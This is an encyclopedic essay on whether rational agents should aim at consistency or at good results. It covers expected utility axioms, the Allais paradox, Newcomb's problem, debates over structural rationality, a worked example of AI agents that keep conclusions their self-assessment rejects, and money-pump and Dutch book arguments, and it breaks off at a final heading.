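# Consistency versus winning: should a rational agent aim to be consistent or to get good results?

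## What the dispute is about

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose given its beliefs and desires. Most of its rules require consistency. An agent's beliefs should fit together, as should its preferences, and its choices should follow from both. Philosophers disagree about why anyone should obey such rules. Some hold that inconsistency is itself irrational, and a few of them extend this to inconsistency with one's own past choices. Others hold that an agent should pursue what is valuable, and that inconsistency matters only as a sign that some belief, preference or choice is mistaken. In everyday life the two views mostly lead to the same choices, because inconsistent people tend to do badly. The disagreement becomes clear when a consistent agent does worse than an inconsistent one, or when becoming consistent would mean giving up something worth having.

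### Preferences, utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An agent that prefers A to B considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson use the word this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), as do most philosophers, though many economists use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better or more preferred ones. At its simplest, it represents only the order of the outcomes, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe a ranking of three holidays as well as 300, 2 and 1 do.

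For risky choices, the numbers must also measure how far apart the options are. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, this is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok also gets 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4.

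This calculation takes for granted that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for that to hold. They used four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
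- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it likes a lottery between B and some third option C at least as much as the same lottery with A in place of B.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility, EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, where each outcome O has probability p. For each agent, this function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Nobody disputes the mathematics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

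The agent doesn't have to do any arithmetic. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, an observer can describe him as paying up to some constant price per life, perhaps $500,000, even if he has never let himself think of a figure.

The theorem also does not settle which utility function to have. A traveller who put Amsterdam first and Cardiff last could satisfy the axioms equally well. Yudkowsky makes the same point with pizza. Someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion can end up paying to swap slices in a circle (a simple money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain). Any of the six strict orderings of the toppings avoids that loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose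 one over another. Steele and Stefánsson accordingly call decision theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate. They also notice that expected utility theory seems to contain two instructions, to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to one's ends. The theorems appear to merge these into one, but there are many ways of being consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

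What consistency includes is also less clear than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or rationality in choosing means, but lists four challenges to it, including risk-aversion and goods that no common scale can measure. The best-known problem case comes from the economist Maurice Allais and uses a draw with 100 tickets. In the first choice, people can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and people can have $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on ticket 1. Many now choose the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to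 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so this pattern violates independence, yet many people see nothing irrational in it.

One reply is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, so it is worse than simply winning nothing, and the violation disappears once the description includes the regret. But Steele and Stefánsson observe that the same move could excuse any violation. Preventing this requires deciding which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. That is a judgement about values, and a defender of consistency for its own sake can't get far without making it.

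### Three different demands

Consistency can mean quite different things. One is coherence at a single moment, which means that an agent's present beliefs, preferences, intentions and choices fit together, whether or not any of them is right. The four axioms are requirements of this kind. A person who prefers tea to coffee all Monday and coffee to tea all Tuesday can satisfy them on both days.

Keeping to a plan requires consistency over time. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to sail past untied, hear them and go home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will stay on their island forever. So he has his crew tie him to the mast. Given what he expects, this is his best choice at the time, but over the whole voyage it would have been better to sail untied and keep going. Decision theorists call an agent naive if it sets out on the best-looking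 path without asking whether it will stay on it, and sophisticated if it predicts its later choices and plans around them, as Ulysses does. A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when another option now looks better.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that resolute choice makes sense on the usual understanding of preference. They argue that if an agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern is already among its present preferences, so following them takes no resoluteness. If it does not care, they see little sense in saying that it chooses against what it prefers, all things considered. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out opposing arguments by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen that rationality sometimes requires sticking to a plan against one's current preferences. For example, someone may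 always mean to save for retirement but prefer one more small indulgence each payday. Each indulgence looks harmless, but together they leave her with a life she did not want. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, even when a different act, taken singly, would serve them better.

This defence of plans rests on results, so it would fail if planners did no better than anyone else. A stricter demand is that an agent choose in line with its earlier choices simply because it made them. For example, a man who joined a choir last year instead of a chess club might now face the same choice again. He has made no promises, his singing has not improved, and he would lose nothing by switching. Someone who makes the stricter demand would say that last year's choice still gives him some reason to stay. Defenders of time-slice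 rationality deny this, because they think that what is rational for an agent now depends only on its present state of mind. Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* applies this view to belief. Hedden would replace conditionalization, a standard rule that ties today's degrees of belief to yesterday's, with a rule about what to believe given the evidence one has today.

### Winning, and by whose measure

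Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the case for results its best-known slogan, that rationality is systematized winning. The idea goes back to his January 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it causes, take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. They nearly always end up with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box end up with $1 million. "Rational agents should WIN", Yudkowsky wrote, and he argued that people should drop a way of reasoning if the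 choices it leads to regularly leave them poorer.

Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) turns this attitude into a method. He would have decision theorists test their theories by their effects, roughly as a pharmacologist tests drugs, and work out the principles afterwards. What counts as winning then depends on what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. But one-boxers do better if the experimenter varies the decision theory that the agent follows and lets the predictor respond to it. An appeal to winning therefore does not by itself settle the argument over Newcomb's problem, and some complain more generally that it gives too little guidance.

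The obvious objection to the slogan is that good decisions can lose. Someone who pays $10 for a coin toss that returns $50 on heads has chosen well even if the coin lands tails, and most lottery winners chose badly. The slogan includes the word "systematized" because the measure has to be expected winning, meaning how well a way of choosing does on average, rather than actual winning. That raises the question of whose expectations to use. A man who is sure that his lottery ticket will win has a high expected return by his own reckoning, but he gains nothing by becoming surer. Greene proposes describing the agent's beliefs in full, imagining a situation that removes the effects of any errors in them, and asking how well a theory does on average there. This method separates the quality of the decision from the quality of the beliefs, which suits the study of decision theories, but the method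 would not identify the man's ticket as a waste of money.

The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* (2023), raises another difficulty, a practical one: success in life is a slow and noisy signal, and people often succeed by working hard and copying their neighbours. Raemon would reserve the word "rationality" for methods of thinking that systematically lead to true beliefs and achieved goals. Results still determine which methods are good under this definition, so the definition amends the slogan more than it rejects it.

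Winning here means doing well by the correct utility function, the one that scores outcomes by what is in fact worth pursuing. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines utility as the extent to which an outcome is "preferred, or preferable", which suggests two readings of "correct". The correct function may be the one that matches the agent's own deepest values, which the agent can misjudge. Or it may match a standard independent of the agent, in which case even the agent's deepest values can be wrong.

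Yudkowsky's companion maxim, that the utility function is not up for grabs, fits the reading on which results are judged by the agent's own values. He was answering an argument that people whose utilities have no upper limit should adopt limited ones, because over infinite time they are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Yudkowsky replied that he values longer life without limit and would not change what he values to protect a theory. Vladimir Nesov and Zack M. Davis, in *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, explain that decision theory is meant to help people win and does not specify what a win is. They allow exceptions when what someone thought they wanted does not reflect what they actually want, or is plainly inconsistent. The second exception is a sizeable concession, since it makes inconsistency a reason to revise one's stated wants. Neither exception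 covers an agent whose real wants are consistent but bad, which is possible if results are judged by a standard independent of the agent.

### Symptom or defect, and a worked example

The dispute raises two questions. The first is whether inconsistency is bad only because it shows that some belief, preference or choice is mistaken (the symptom view), or is a failure of rationality in its own right (the defect view). The second is whether an agent, or a method for making decisions, that keeps removing its own contradictions will tend to arrive at the right values.

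Suppose that options X, Y and Z are truly worth 10, 9 and 0, and that an agent repeatedly chooses between two of them, with each pair coming up equally often. An agent that always ranks Z over Y over X is consistent, because its ranking is complete, transitive and never changes. But it gets 9 from X and Y and nothing from either pair that includes Z, for an average of 3. A second agent always rejects Z but picks at random between X and Y. It averages 9.5 on that pair, gets 9 from Y and Z and 10 from X and Z, and so averages 9.5 overall. Its random picks would be consistent if it were indifferent between X and Y, but suppose it is convinced each time that it has chosen the better one, so that no single ranking fits its choices.

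| Way of choosing | Fits one ranking? | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Z over Y over X | Yes | 3 |
| Rejects Z, random between X and Y | No | 9.5 |
| Rejects Z, settles on X | Yes | 9.67 |
| Rejects Z, settles on Y | Yes | 9.33 |
| Draws one ranking of all three by lot and keeps it | Yes | 6.33, averaged over the draws |
| Flips a coin at every pair | No | 6.33 |

Making the wavering agent consistent raises its average to 9.67 if it settles on X and lowers it to 9.33 if it settles on Y. If it chooses between them by coin flip, the expected result is 9.5, the same as before. The last two rows show the same thing for an agent that knows nothing about any of the options, because a randomly drawn ranking gives each option an even chance in every pair, just as flipping a coin each time does. Becoming consistent raises the expected result only if something makes the agent more likely to settle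 on the better option. If reflection leads the agent to X with probability p, the expected gain is (p − ½)/3, which is at most 0.17. The agent that ranks Z first falls 6.67 short of the best possible average, and its ranking contains no inconsistency to alert it.

The example leaves out trade, where wavering could cost the agent a fee each time it swapped X for Y and back. It also tells us more about the results of consistency than about whether inconsistency is a fault. Someone who holds the defect view can accept every number in the table and still say that the wavering agent is less rational than the one that ranks Z first, because on that view rationality doesn't depend on how much an agent gets.

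## Whether incoherence is a fault in itself

A shopper intends to go to the supermarket today. She believes that to do so she must get on her bicycle now, but she does not intend to get on it. A listener can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she needs groceries or whether a bus would have taken her there. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), a survey by Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, who disagree about what has gone wrong. Worsnip holds the defect view, on which the clash between her attitudes is itself the fault. Kiesewetter holds a version of the symptom view, on which at least one of her attitudes must be unreasonable.

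### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers call agents structurally rational when their attitudes cohere, and substantively rational when they respond correctly to their reasons, the considerations that count for or against believing or doing something. A man who bets his life savings on a horse is usually ignoring strong reasons not to, but his attitudes may still cohere, since he may expect the horse to win, want the money and intend to bet.

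We need very little information to judge that someone is structurally irrational. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will want him to drop the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist will want him to drop the second, and someone with no politics may not know which he should drop, but they can all agree that he should not hold both. The fault lies in the combination, whatever the beliefs are about. Combinations can also be unreasonable without being incoherent. There may be nothing wrong with intending to go to a job interview tomorrow, or with intending to wear swim shorts tomorrow, but facts about interviews give good reasons against doing both.

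John Broome, whose *Rationality through Reasoning* (2013) is the fullest statement of the defect view, thinks that coherence is all there is to rationality. In one of his arguments, a woman named Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know about it, so she isn't irrational if she eats. Broome concludes that being rational can't consist in responding to reasons, because rationality depends only on what is in the mind, whereas reasons depend on the world. Kiesewetter and Errol Lord answer this example by arguing that rationality concerns only the reasons that an agent's evidence makes available, and Lois has no evidence of salmonella. Broome's position is also hard to extend to belief, because most philosophers consider people irrational if they ignore their evidence, however coherent their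 beliefs are.

Worsnip accepts both kinds of rationality and denies that either reduces to the other. In *What is (In)coherence?* (2018) he proposes that attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is a tendency to revise them on seeing them side by side. If the shopper sees plainly that she must ride now, has no intention of riding, and feels no pressure to change anything, it is doubtful that she intends to go shopping, and perhaps she only likes the idea. This account explains incoherence without mentioning evidence or results, which suits the defect view. It has difficulty with akrasia, which is believing that one ought to do something and not intending to do it. Some smokers seem to be fully aware that they ought to stop and that they don't intend to, yet feel no tendency to revise either attitude. Worsnip has to deny either that such people exist or that they are incoherent. Even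 if his account is right about what incoherence is, it does not yet give anyone a reason to avoid it.

### Bootstrapping and the scope of requirements

One possible explanation of the shopper's mistake is that her intention to go to the supermarket gives her a reason to get on the bicycle. Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) contains the standard objection. Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If intentions created reasons for the means, Jo would have a reason to use the cleaver just because Jo had formed a monstrous plan. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Broome pointed out that the problem is equally serious for beliefs. Every proposition entails itself, so if believing something were a reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself.

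Darwall's solution, which Broome and many others share, is to say that Jo would violate a requirement of coherence by not intending to use the cleaver, and that this implies nothing about what Jo has reason to do. The wording of the requirement then becomes important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of Ava, an environmentalist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Write B for her belief that she ought to do this, I for her intending to do it, and R(…) for "rationality requires that …". There are two ways to forbid akrasia:

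- **Narrow scope:** B → R(I). If she has the belief, rationality requires her to have the intention.
- **Wide scope:** R(B → I). Rationality requires that she have the intention if she has the belief.

Because Ava has the belief, the narrow-scope version implies that rationality requires her to intend to kill everyone. The wide-scope version does not imply this, because she can also satisfy it by giving up the belief. Similarly, the shopper can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by deciding to ride, abandoning the trip, or changing her mind about needing the bicycle if she finds evidence that she doesn't.

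Defenders of narrow scope, including Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, object that these ways out are not equally good. Forming an intention because one believes one ought to is sensible, but dropping the belief because one lacks the intention looks like rationalization. Wide-scope theorists usually answer that separate rules govern what one may base an attitude on. A more serious problem is that bootstrapping may return even with wide scope if people have reason to satisfy the requirement. Kieran Setiya imagines that Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief. Her only way of becoming coherent is to form the intention, so if a reason to achieve something is also a reason to take the only means to it, she has a reason to intend mass murder. Broome rejects that principle about means. Michael Bratman, who thinks that the reason for coherence is a reason to govern oneself, says that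 it lapses when an agent can't change her attitudes. Both replies avoid the conclusion, but Broome's rejects a very natural principle, and Bratman's makes coherence matter only when it serves something else.

### Kolodny's arguments

Kolodny thinks it is a mistake to assume that there is always a reason to be coherent. *Why Be Rational?* (2005) asks what such a reason could be. Christine Korsgaard says that coherence is necessary for being an agent, Bratman says it is necessary for governing oneself, and Carl Mildenberger says it makes people understandable to others. Each proposal works only if coherence always contributes to the good in question and there is always a reason to want that good. But the shopper is still an agent, and her friends have no trouble understanding her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing proposal has been shown to meet both conditions.

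Nicholas Southwood argues that we need no further reason to be coherent, just as H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that nobody can justify morality by appealing to something else. Kolodny finds it fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake. The comparison with morality doesn't settle this, because "it would hurt her" seems to be a reason by itself, but it is not obvious that "it would make my attitudes fit together" is one.

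Kolodny's other main argument is about what people consider when they make up their minds. Someone deciding whether a bridge is closed looks for signs and barriers, and asks people who have just come from there. If she finds conclusive evidence that the bridge is closed, she believes it because of that evidence. She gains nothing by also reflecting that, having judged the evidence conclusive, she would be incoherent not to believe it. *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (Daoust 2023) sets out the argument with some improvements by Worsnip. Superfluous considerations are often harmless, as when a juror hears ten more witnesses confirm an alibi that five have already established, but counting coherence as an extra reason would mean counting the same evidence twice. Coherence also differs from a bribe, which can be a reason to want a belief without being evidence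 that the belief is true, because coherence need not make the belief worth having.

If that is right, it is puzzling that calling someone irrational sounds like serious criticism. Kolodny's explanation, the transparency account, is that incoherent people fail to have an attitude that they believe they have conclusive reason to have. So to them, what coherence requires always looks like what their reasons require. Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* (2009), argues that this explanation fails. People also criticize incoherence in others, and how things look to the person being criticized does not explain why. The account also fits akrasia much better than it fits the shopper, who may have no belief about whether she ought to ride.

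In later papers, including *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), Kolodny treats requirements of coherence themselves as a myth. He suggests that people whose attitudes clash have usually failed to respond to some of their reasons, and that philosophers have mistaken this failure for the violation of an additional rule. Kiesewetter is also suspicious of rules that nobody has a reason to follow. According to a review in *Mind* of his book *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), he argues that it is unclear what it would mean to call such a rule a requirement of rationality.

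### Kiesewetter's version of the symptom view

Kiesewetter proposes defining incoherence in terms of reasons. A set of attitudes is structurally irrational if having it guarantees that at least one of them is not substantively rational, whatever the agent's situation and therefore whatever reasons the agent has. Lacking an intention counts as an attitude here. The attitude at fault can vary with the situation. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it will not may have evidence for rain today and against it tomorrow, but the evidence cannot sufficiently support both beliefs on either day.

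The definition distinguishes structural irrationality from ordinary unreasonableness like the gambler's, whose attitudes include a mistake but don't guarantee one. It also explains how an observer who knows so little about the shopper can tell that she has made a mistake. If she has decisive reason to go and needs the bicycle, she is wrong not to intend to ride. If she has decisive reason to stay in, she is wrong to intend to go. If her evidence suggests that she could easily walk, she is wrong to believe that she needs the bicycle. She also needs no separate reason to avoid such a set of attitudes, because she already has reason to correct whichever one is mistaken.

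The definition does not rule out every contradiction. An author may believe each claim in her book and also believe, as she writes in the preface, that the book doubtless contains an error. These beliefs cannot all be true, but she may have good evidence for every one of them, so holding them together does not guarantee that any of them is unreasonable. Many philosophers think that such an author is perfectly rational, and Worsnip has argued that she is not even structurally irrational. The two sides can agree on this case.

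Akratic beliefs are more troublesome. Suppose a student works out a sum correctly, and a teacher who is nearly always right mistakenly tells her that her working is faulty. Her evidence may then support both her answer and the belief that her evidence does not support that answer. In *Coherence and Knowability*, Rosa doubts that views like Kiesewetter's can explain what is wrong with some combinations of this kind, and suggests instead that incoherent attitudes cannot all be knowledge. If the student knows that her evidence does not support her answer, then it does not, and so she does not know the answer. Rosa's explanation still makes incoherence a sign of some further failure, but the failure is one of knowledge rather than of following the evidence.

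### Two cases in which each attitude is permissible

The most common objection to Kiesewetter's definition is that incoherent attitudes can each be permissible. Suppose the shopper has good enough reasons either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home, and she rightly believes, on her evidence, that she would need the bicycle to go. It is permissible for her to intend to go. Since it is also permissible for her to stay at home, it is permissible for her not to intend to ride. None of this is unreasonable by itself, so nothing guarantees that she has made a mistake, yet she seems as muddled as before. Broome and Jonathan Way both use cases of this kind.

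Julia Staffel gives an example with credences, or degrees of belief. Evidence is often vague, and it might permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in some proposition p. It would then permit either 0.4 or 0.39 in not-p. Someone with 0.61 in p and 0.4 in not-p has two permissible credences, but they add up to 1.01 when they should add up to 1. If she paid 61 cents for a ticket worth $1 if p is true and 40 cents for one worth $1 if it is false, she would lose a cent whatever happened. (There is also an argument that credences like hers are needlessly inaccurate.)

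Kolodny and Lord reply that adopting an intention can change a person's reasons. Before the shopper decided to go, she was free to ride the bicycle or not, but now that she intends to go, she must intend to ride. Similarly, Lord says that settling on a credence of 0.61 in p would rule out 0.4 in not-p. This looks like bootstrapping again, but it is a milder kind, because the trip was permissible to begin with and the same reply would not give Jo a reason to pick up the cleaver. But the shopper may still call off the trip at any moment, and it is hard to see why an intention she is free to drop should oblige her to do more than drop it or act on it.

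Kiesewetter argues that the idle intention is itself the mistake, because an intention that one will not carry out puts one at risk of wasting time and effort. The shopper might turn down a lunch invitation to keep the afternoon free, or neglect to look for dinner in the freezer. This seems a better diagnosis, because it identifies something bad about her condition that does not depend on a preference for tidiness. But the definition requires every such intention to carry some risk of waste, however slight. A single possible shopper whose idle intention put nothing at risk would be a counterexample.

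Appealing to waste does not help with the credences, where the replies depend on one's view of evidence. One reply is that evidence never permits more than one exact credence, so at least one of the two numbers was already wrong. Another is that vague evidence calls for a vague credence, perhaps the whole range from 0.6 to 0.61, so a person who settles on exactly 0.61 has already gone beyond the evidence. Either reply would save the definition, but both are controversial.

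A symptom theorist might do better to give up the claim that one attitude in the set must be at fault. The job interview and the swim shorts show that there can be good reasons against a combination when there are none against its parts. The evidence might allow 0.6 with 0.4, or 0.61 with 0.39, but not one number from each pair. A defender of the defect view will say that the evidence never allows the mixture because the mixture is incoherent. For credences that answer is plausible, and it gives the defect view its best support in this debate. It is less convincing for the shopper, who has ordinary reasons to give up her combination of attitudes, since it will keep her from the supermarket and may also spoil her afternoon at home.

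### Coherence in deliberation, and incoherence as a bad habit

In reply to Kolodny's argument about deliberation, Worsnip grants that people should not weigh coherence against evidence when they decide what to believe, but he thinks coherence has an earlier role. As Daoust summarizes the idea, a person deciding how to spend the day first lists the options, then considers the reasons for and against each, and then chooses. Coherence matters when she makes the list. She can leave off "go to the park and do not go to the park" without asking whether it would be fun. Similarly, the shopper should choose between riding to the supermarket and staying at home, and should never consider "intend to go, but don't intend to ride" as an option.

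Worsnip's proposal shows how coherence could guide thought without being counted twice, but it does less to show that incoherence is bad in itself. Anyone who cares about results will also leave impossible plans off the list, because nobody can carry them out. The proposal must therefore cover combinations that people can have and might even benefit from having, which are the cases in dispute.

Daoust questions whether coherence and evidence are as separate as both sides assume. The philosopher Susan Haack compared justifying a belief to filling in a crossword, where an entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. If she is right, considering whether a new belief coheres with existing ones is part of finding out what the evidence supports. Kolodny could reject Haack's picture, but he would then need to argue that coherence has no part in justification, a much larger claim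 than the one he set out to defend.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio denies that there are general requirements of coherence. In her view, the problem with incoherent people is that they manifest bad dispositions, tendencies that conflict with being good at following one's reasons. Someone who keeps a belief after a credible warning about their own reasoning may be lucky, and the belief may even be justified. But they would probably have kept it if the warning had been correct, and such warnings usually are. It would be better to ignore only the misleading warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio considers dispositions that discriminate in this way "not normally humanly feasible", because they would require people to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

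This view avoids the problem with the optional shopping trip, because the shopper can show a bad habit even if each of her attitudes is permissible. It is also a kind of symptom view, since it treats incoherence as a sign that someone manages their attitudes badly, rather than that any particular attitude is faulty. However, its criticism of people who ignore warnings depends on which dispositions an agent can have.

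### Agents that reject their own conclusions

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that some AI agents might be able to have the disposition that Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people cannot have. In the paper's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A very reliable evaluator then warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. One might want to add a veto that makes the agent abandon any conclusion its self-assessment rejects.

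The veto is sensible for an agent with no other evidence. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each drawn a warning, 900 from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and giving up either kind scores nothing. An agent that gives up every conclusion scores 0, and an agent that keeps them all scores −800.

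Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones and scores 50. The self-assessment cannot use this signal. It approves a conclusion only when a separate check of the reasoning is favourable.

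| Signal | Separate check | Sound | Defective | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The agent is akratic in the 101 cases of the second row. A veto would make it give up all 101 conclusions, of which 57 are sound and 44 defective, and its score would fall from 50 to 37. The veto would make a difference only where the self-assessment disagrees with the agent. In those cases the self-assessment is wrong more often than right, although it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall.

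Agolli chose these numbers to show that such an agent is possible, and does not claim that any current system is one. The paper cites some suggestive experiments on language models. Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions their classifier scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the model's own judgement of its answers scored 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicted whether it would change an answer after contrary advice. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, while the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, which no study has yet measured.

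If an agent of this kind exists, it does not have the bad habit that Lasonen-Aarnio criticizes, because it does not ignore its self-assessment indiscriminately. Among the conclusions that fail the self-assessment, it keeps 95% of the sound ones and only 5% of the defective ones. The self-assessment is still useful to the agent. Of the conclusions it keeps, only 1 in 39 of those that pass is defective, compared with 44 in 101 of those that fail. If checking a conclusion before reporting it takes 0.2 points off the agent's score, the agent does best to keep these disputed conclusions and check them first.

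None of this refutes the defect view. A wide-scope requirement forbids the agent to hold a belief while judging it unjustified, but leaves open which of the two to give up, so the veto goes beyond the requirement. The agent could also become coherent in a better way if its self-assessment could use the internal signal. It would then approve all 140 conclusions it keeps, and the score would stay at 50.

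The conflict alone does not show which of these repairs an agent needs. Agolli also describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly rates the conclusion as unsupported, but the agent keeps it. This agent should give up its conclusion, whereas the one that found the security flaw should correct its self-assessment. To tell which repair is needed, a designer has to find out how well the agent and its self-assessment each distinguish good reasoning from bad when they disagree.

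## Trading in a circle and what it proves

A natural way to argue for consistent preferences is to show that inconsistent ones are expensive. The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump, of which the pizza swaps were a simple case. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends it at length, and begins with a story based on an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. An academic can have one of three contracts:

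- A: full professor, $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, $5,500 a year
- C: assistant professor, $6,000 a year

He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. In the story, a corrupt dean takes a $20 bribe for every change of contract, but the argument works even if each bribe is one cent. The academic starts with A.

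| Trade | Gives up | Receives | His reason | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1,000 more pay | 1 cent |
| 2 | C | B | Higher rank for $500 less | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | Higher rank for $500 less | 3 cents |

He now has the contract he started with but is three cents poorer. His preferences are the same as before, so the dean can start again.

### What the loss reveals

The academic ends up with something he himself considers worse than what he could have had for free, and Gustafsson's argument rests on this rather than on the lost money. Three cents is a trivial loss, the academic may never meet another dean like this one, and he could avoid the loss by staying away from the dean. Someone who doesn't care about money also does nothing irrational by giving it away, so the payment in the argument can be anything the agent would rather keep.

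The problem arises even without trading. If the dean offers all three contracts at once and asks the academic to sign one, the academic will prefer one of the others to whichever he signs. Davidson and his colleagues may have meant to show only this.

Frank Ramsey had already used a similar argument about degrees of belief in the 1920s. As *The Next Swan* explains, he thought that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning better", which philosophers now call a Dutch book. The person in the previous section who paid $1.01 for two tickets, exactly one of which would pay $1, had accepted a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this danger only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show. But he also wrote that such a person's choices would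 depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he considered absurd. Even if no bookie ever offers her a bet, the ticket buyer values a dollar at $1.01 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes whole.

On this reading, which Brian Skyrms and David Christensen later developed, the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that is already there. That suits the defect view, because the loss is then not what makes inconsistency bad. The argument is meant to show that valuing one thing at two prices is a mistake, but someone who holds the symptom view can agree, since at least one of the prices must be wrong.

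A guaranteed loss doesn't always indicate a fault, however. Suppose that a husband's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 and his wife's is 0.5. A bookie sells him a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 60 cents, and buys an identical ticket from her for 50 cents. The couple lose 10 cents whatever the weather, but their disagreement isn't irrational. Christensen used such cases against the view that one person's credences must agree over time. A bookie can exploit the difference between a person's earlier and later credences in the same way. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), also questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational.

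The academic can't use this defence, because he has all three preferences at once. Brian Hedden, who defends time-slice rationality, compares a person's successive selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally but together get a worse result for both. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things, whereas the academic wants the same things throughout, so his successive selves should have no trouble cooperating.

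Even a reasonable preference, such as wanting more money, can lead to a loss if the offers never end. Imagine a trader who gives someone a little more money each time she accepts an offer, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops. At every step she would gain by accepting once more and then stopping, yet accepting forever leaves her poorer. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If she foresaw that she would accept all the later ones, she would refuse the first because it leads to the fee. He only sketches what she should do instead.

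### Seeing the trades coming

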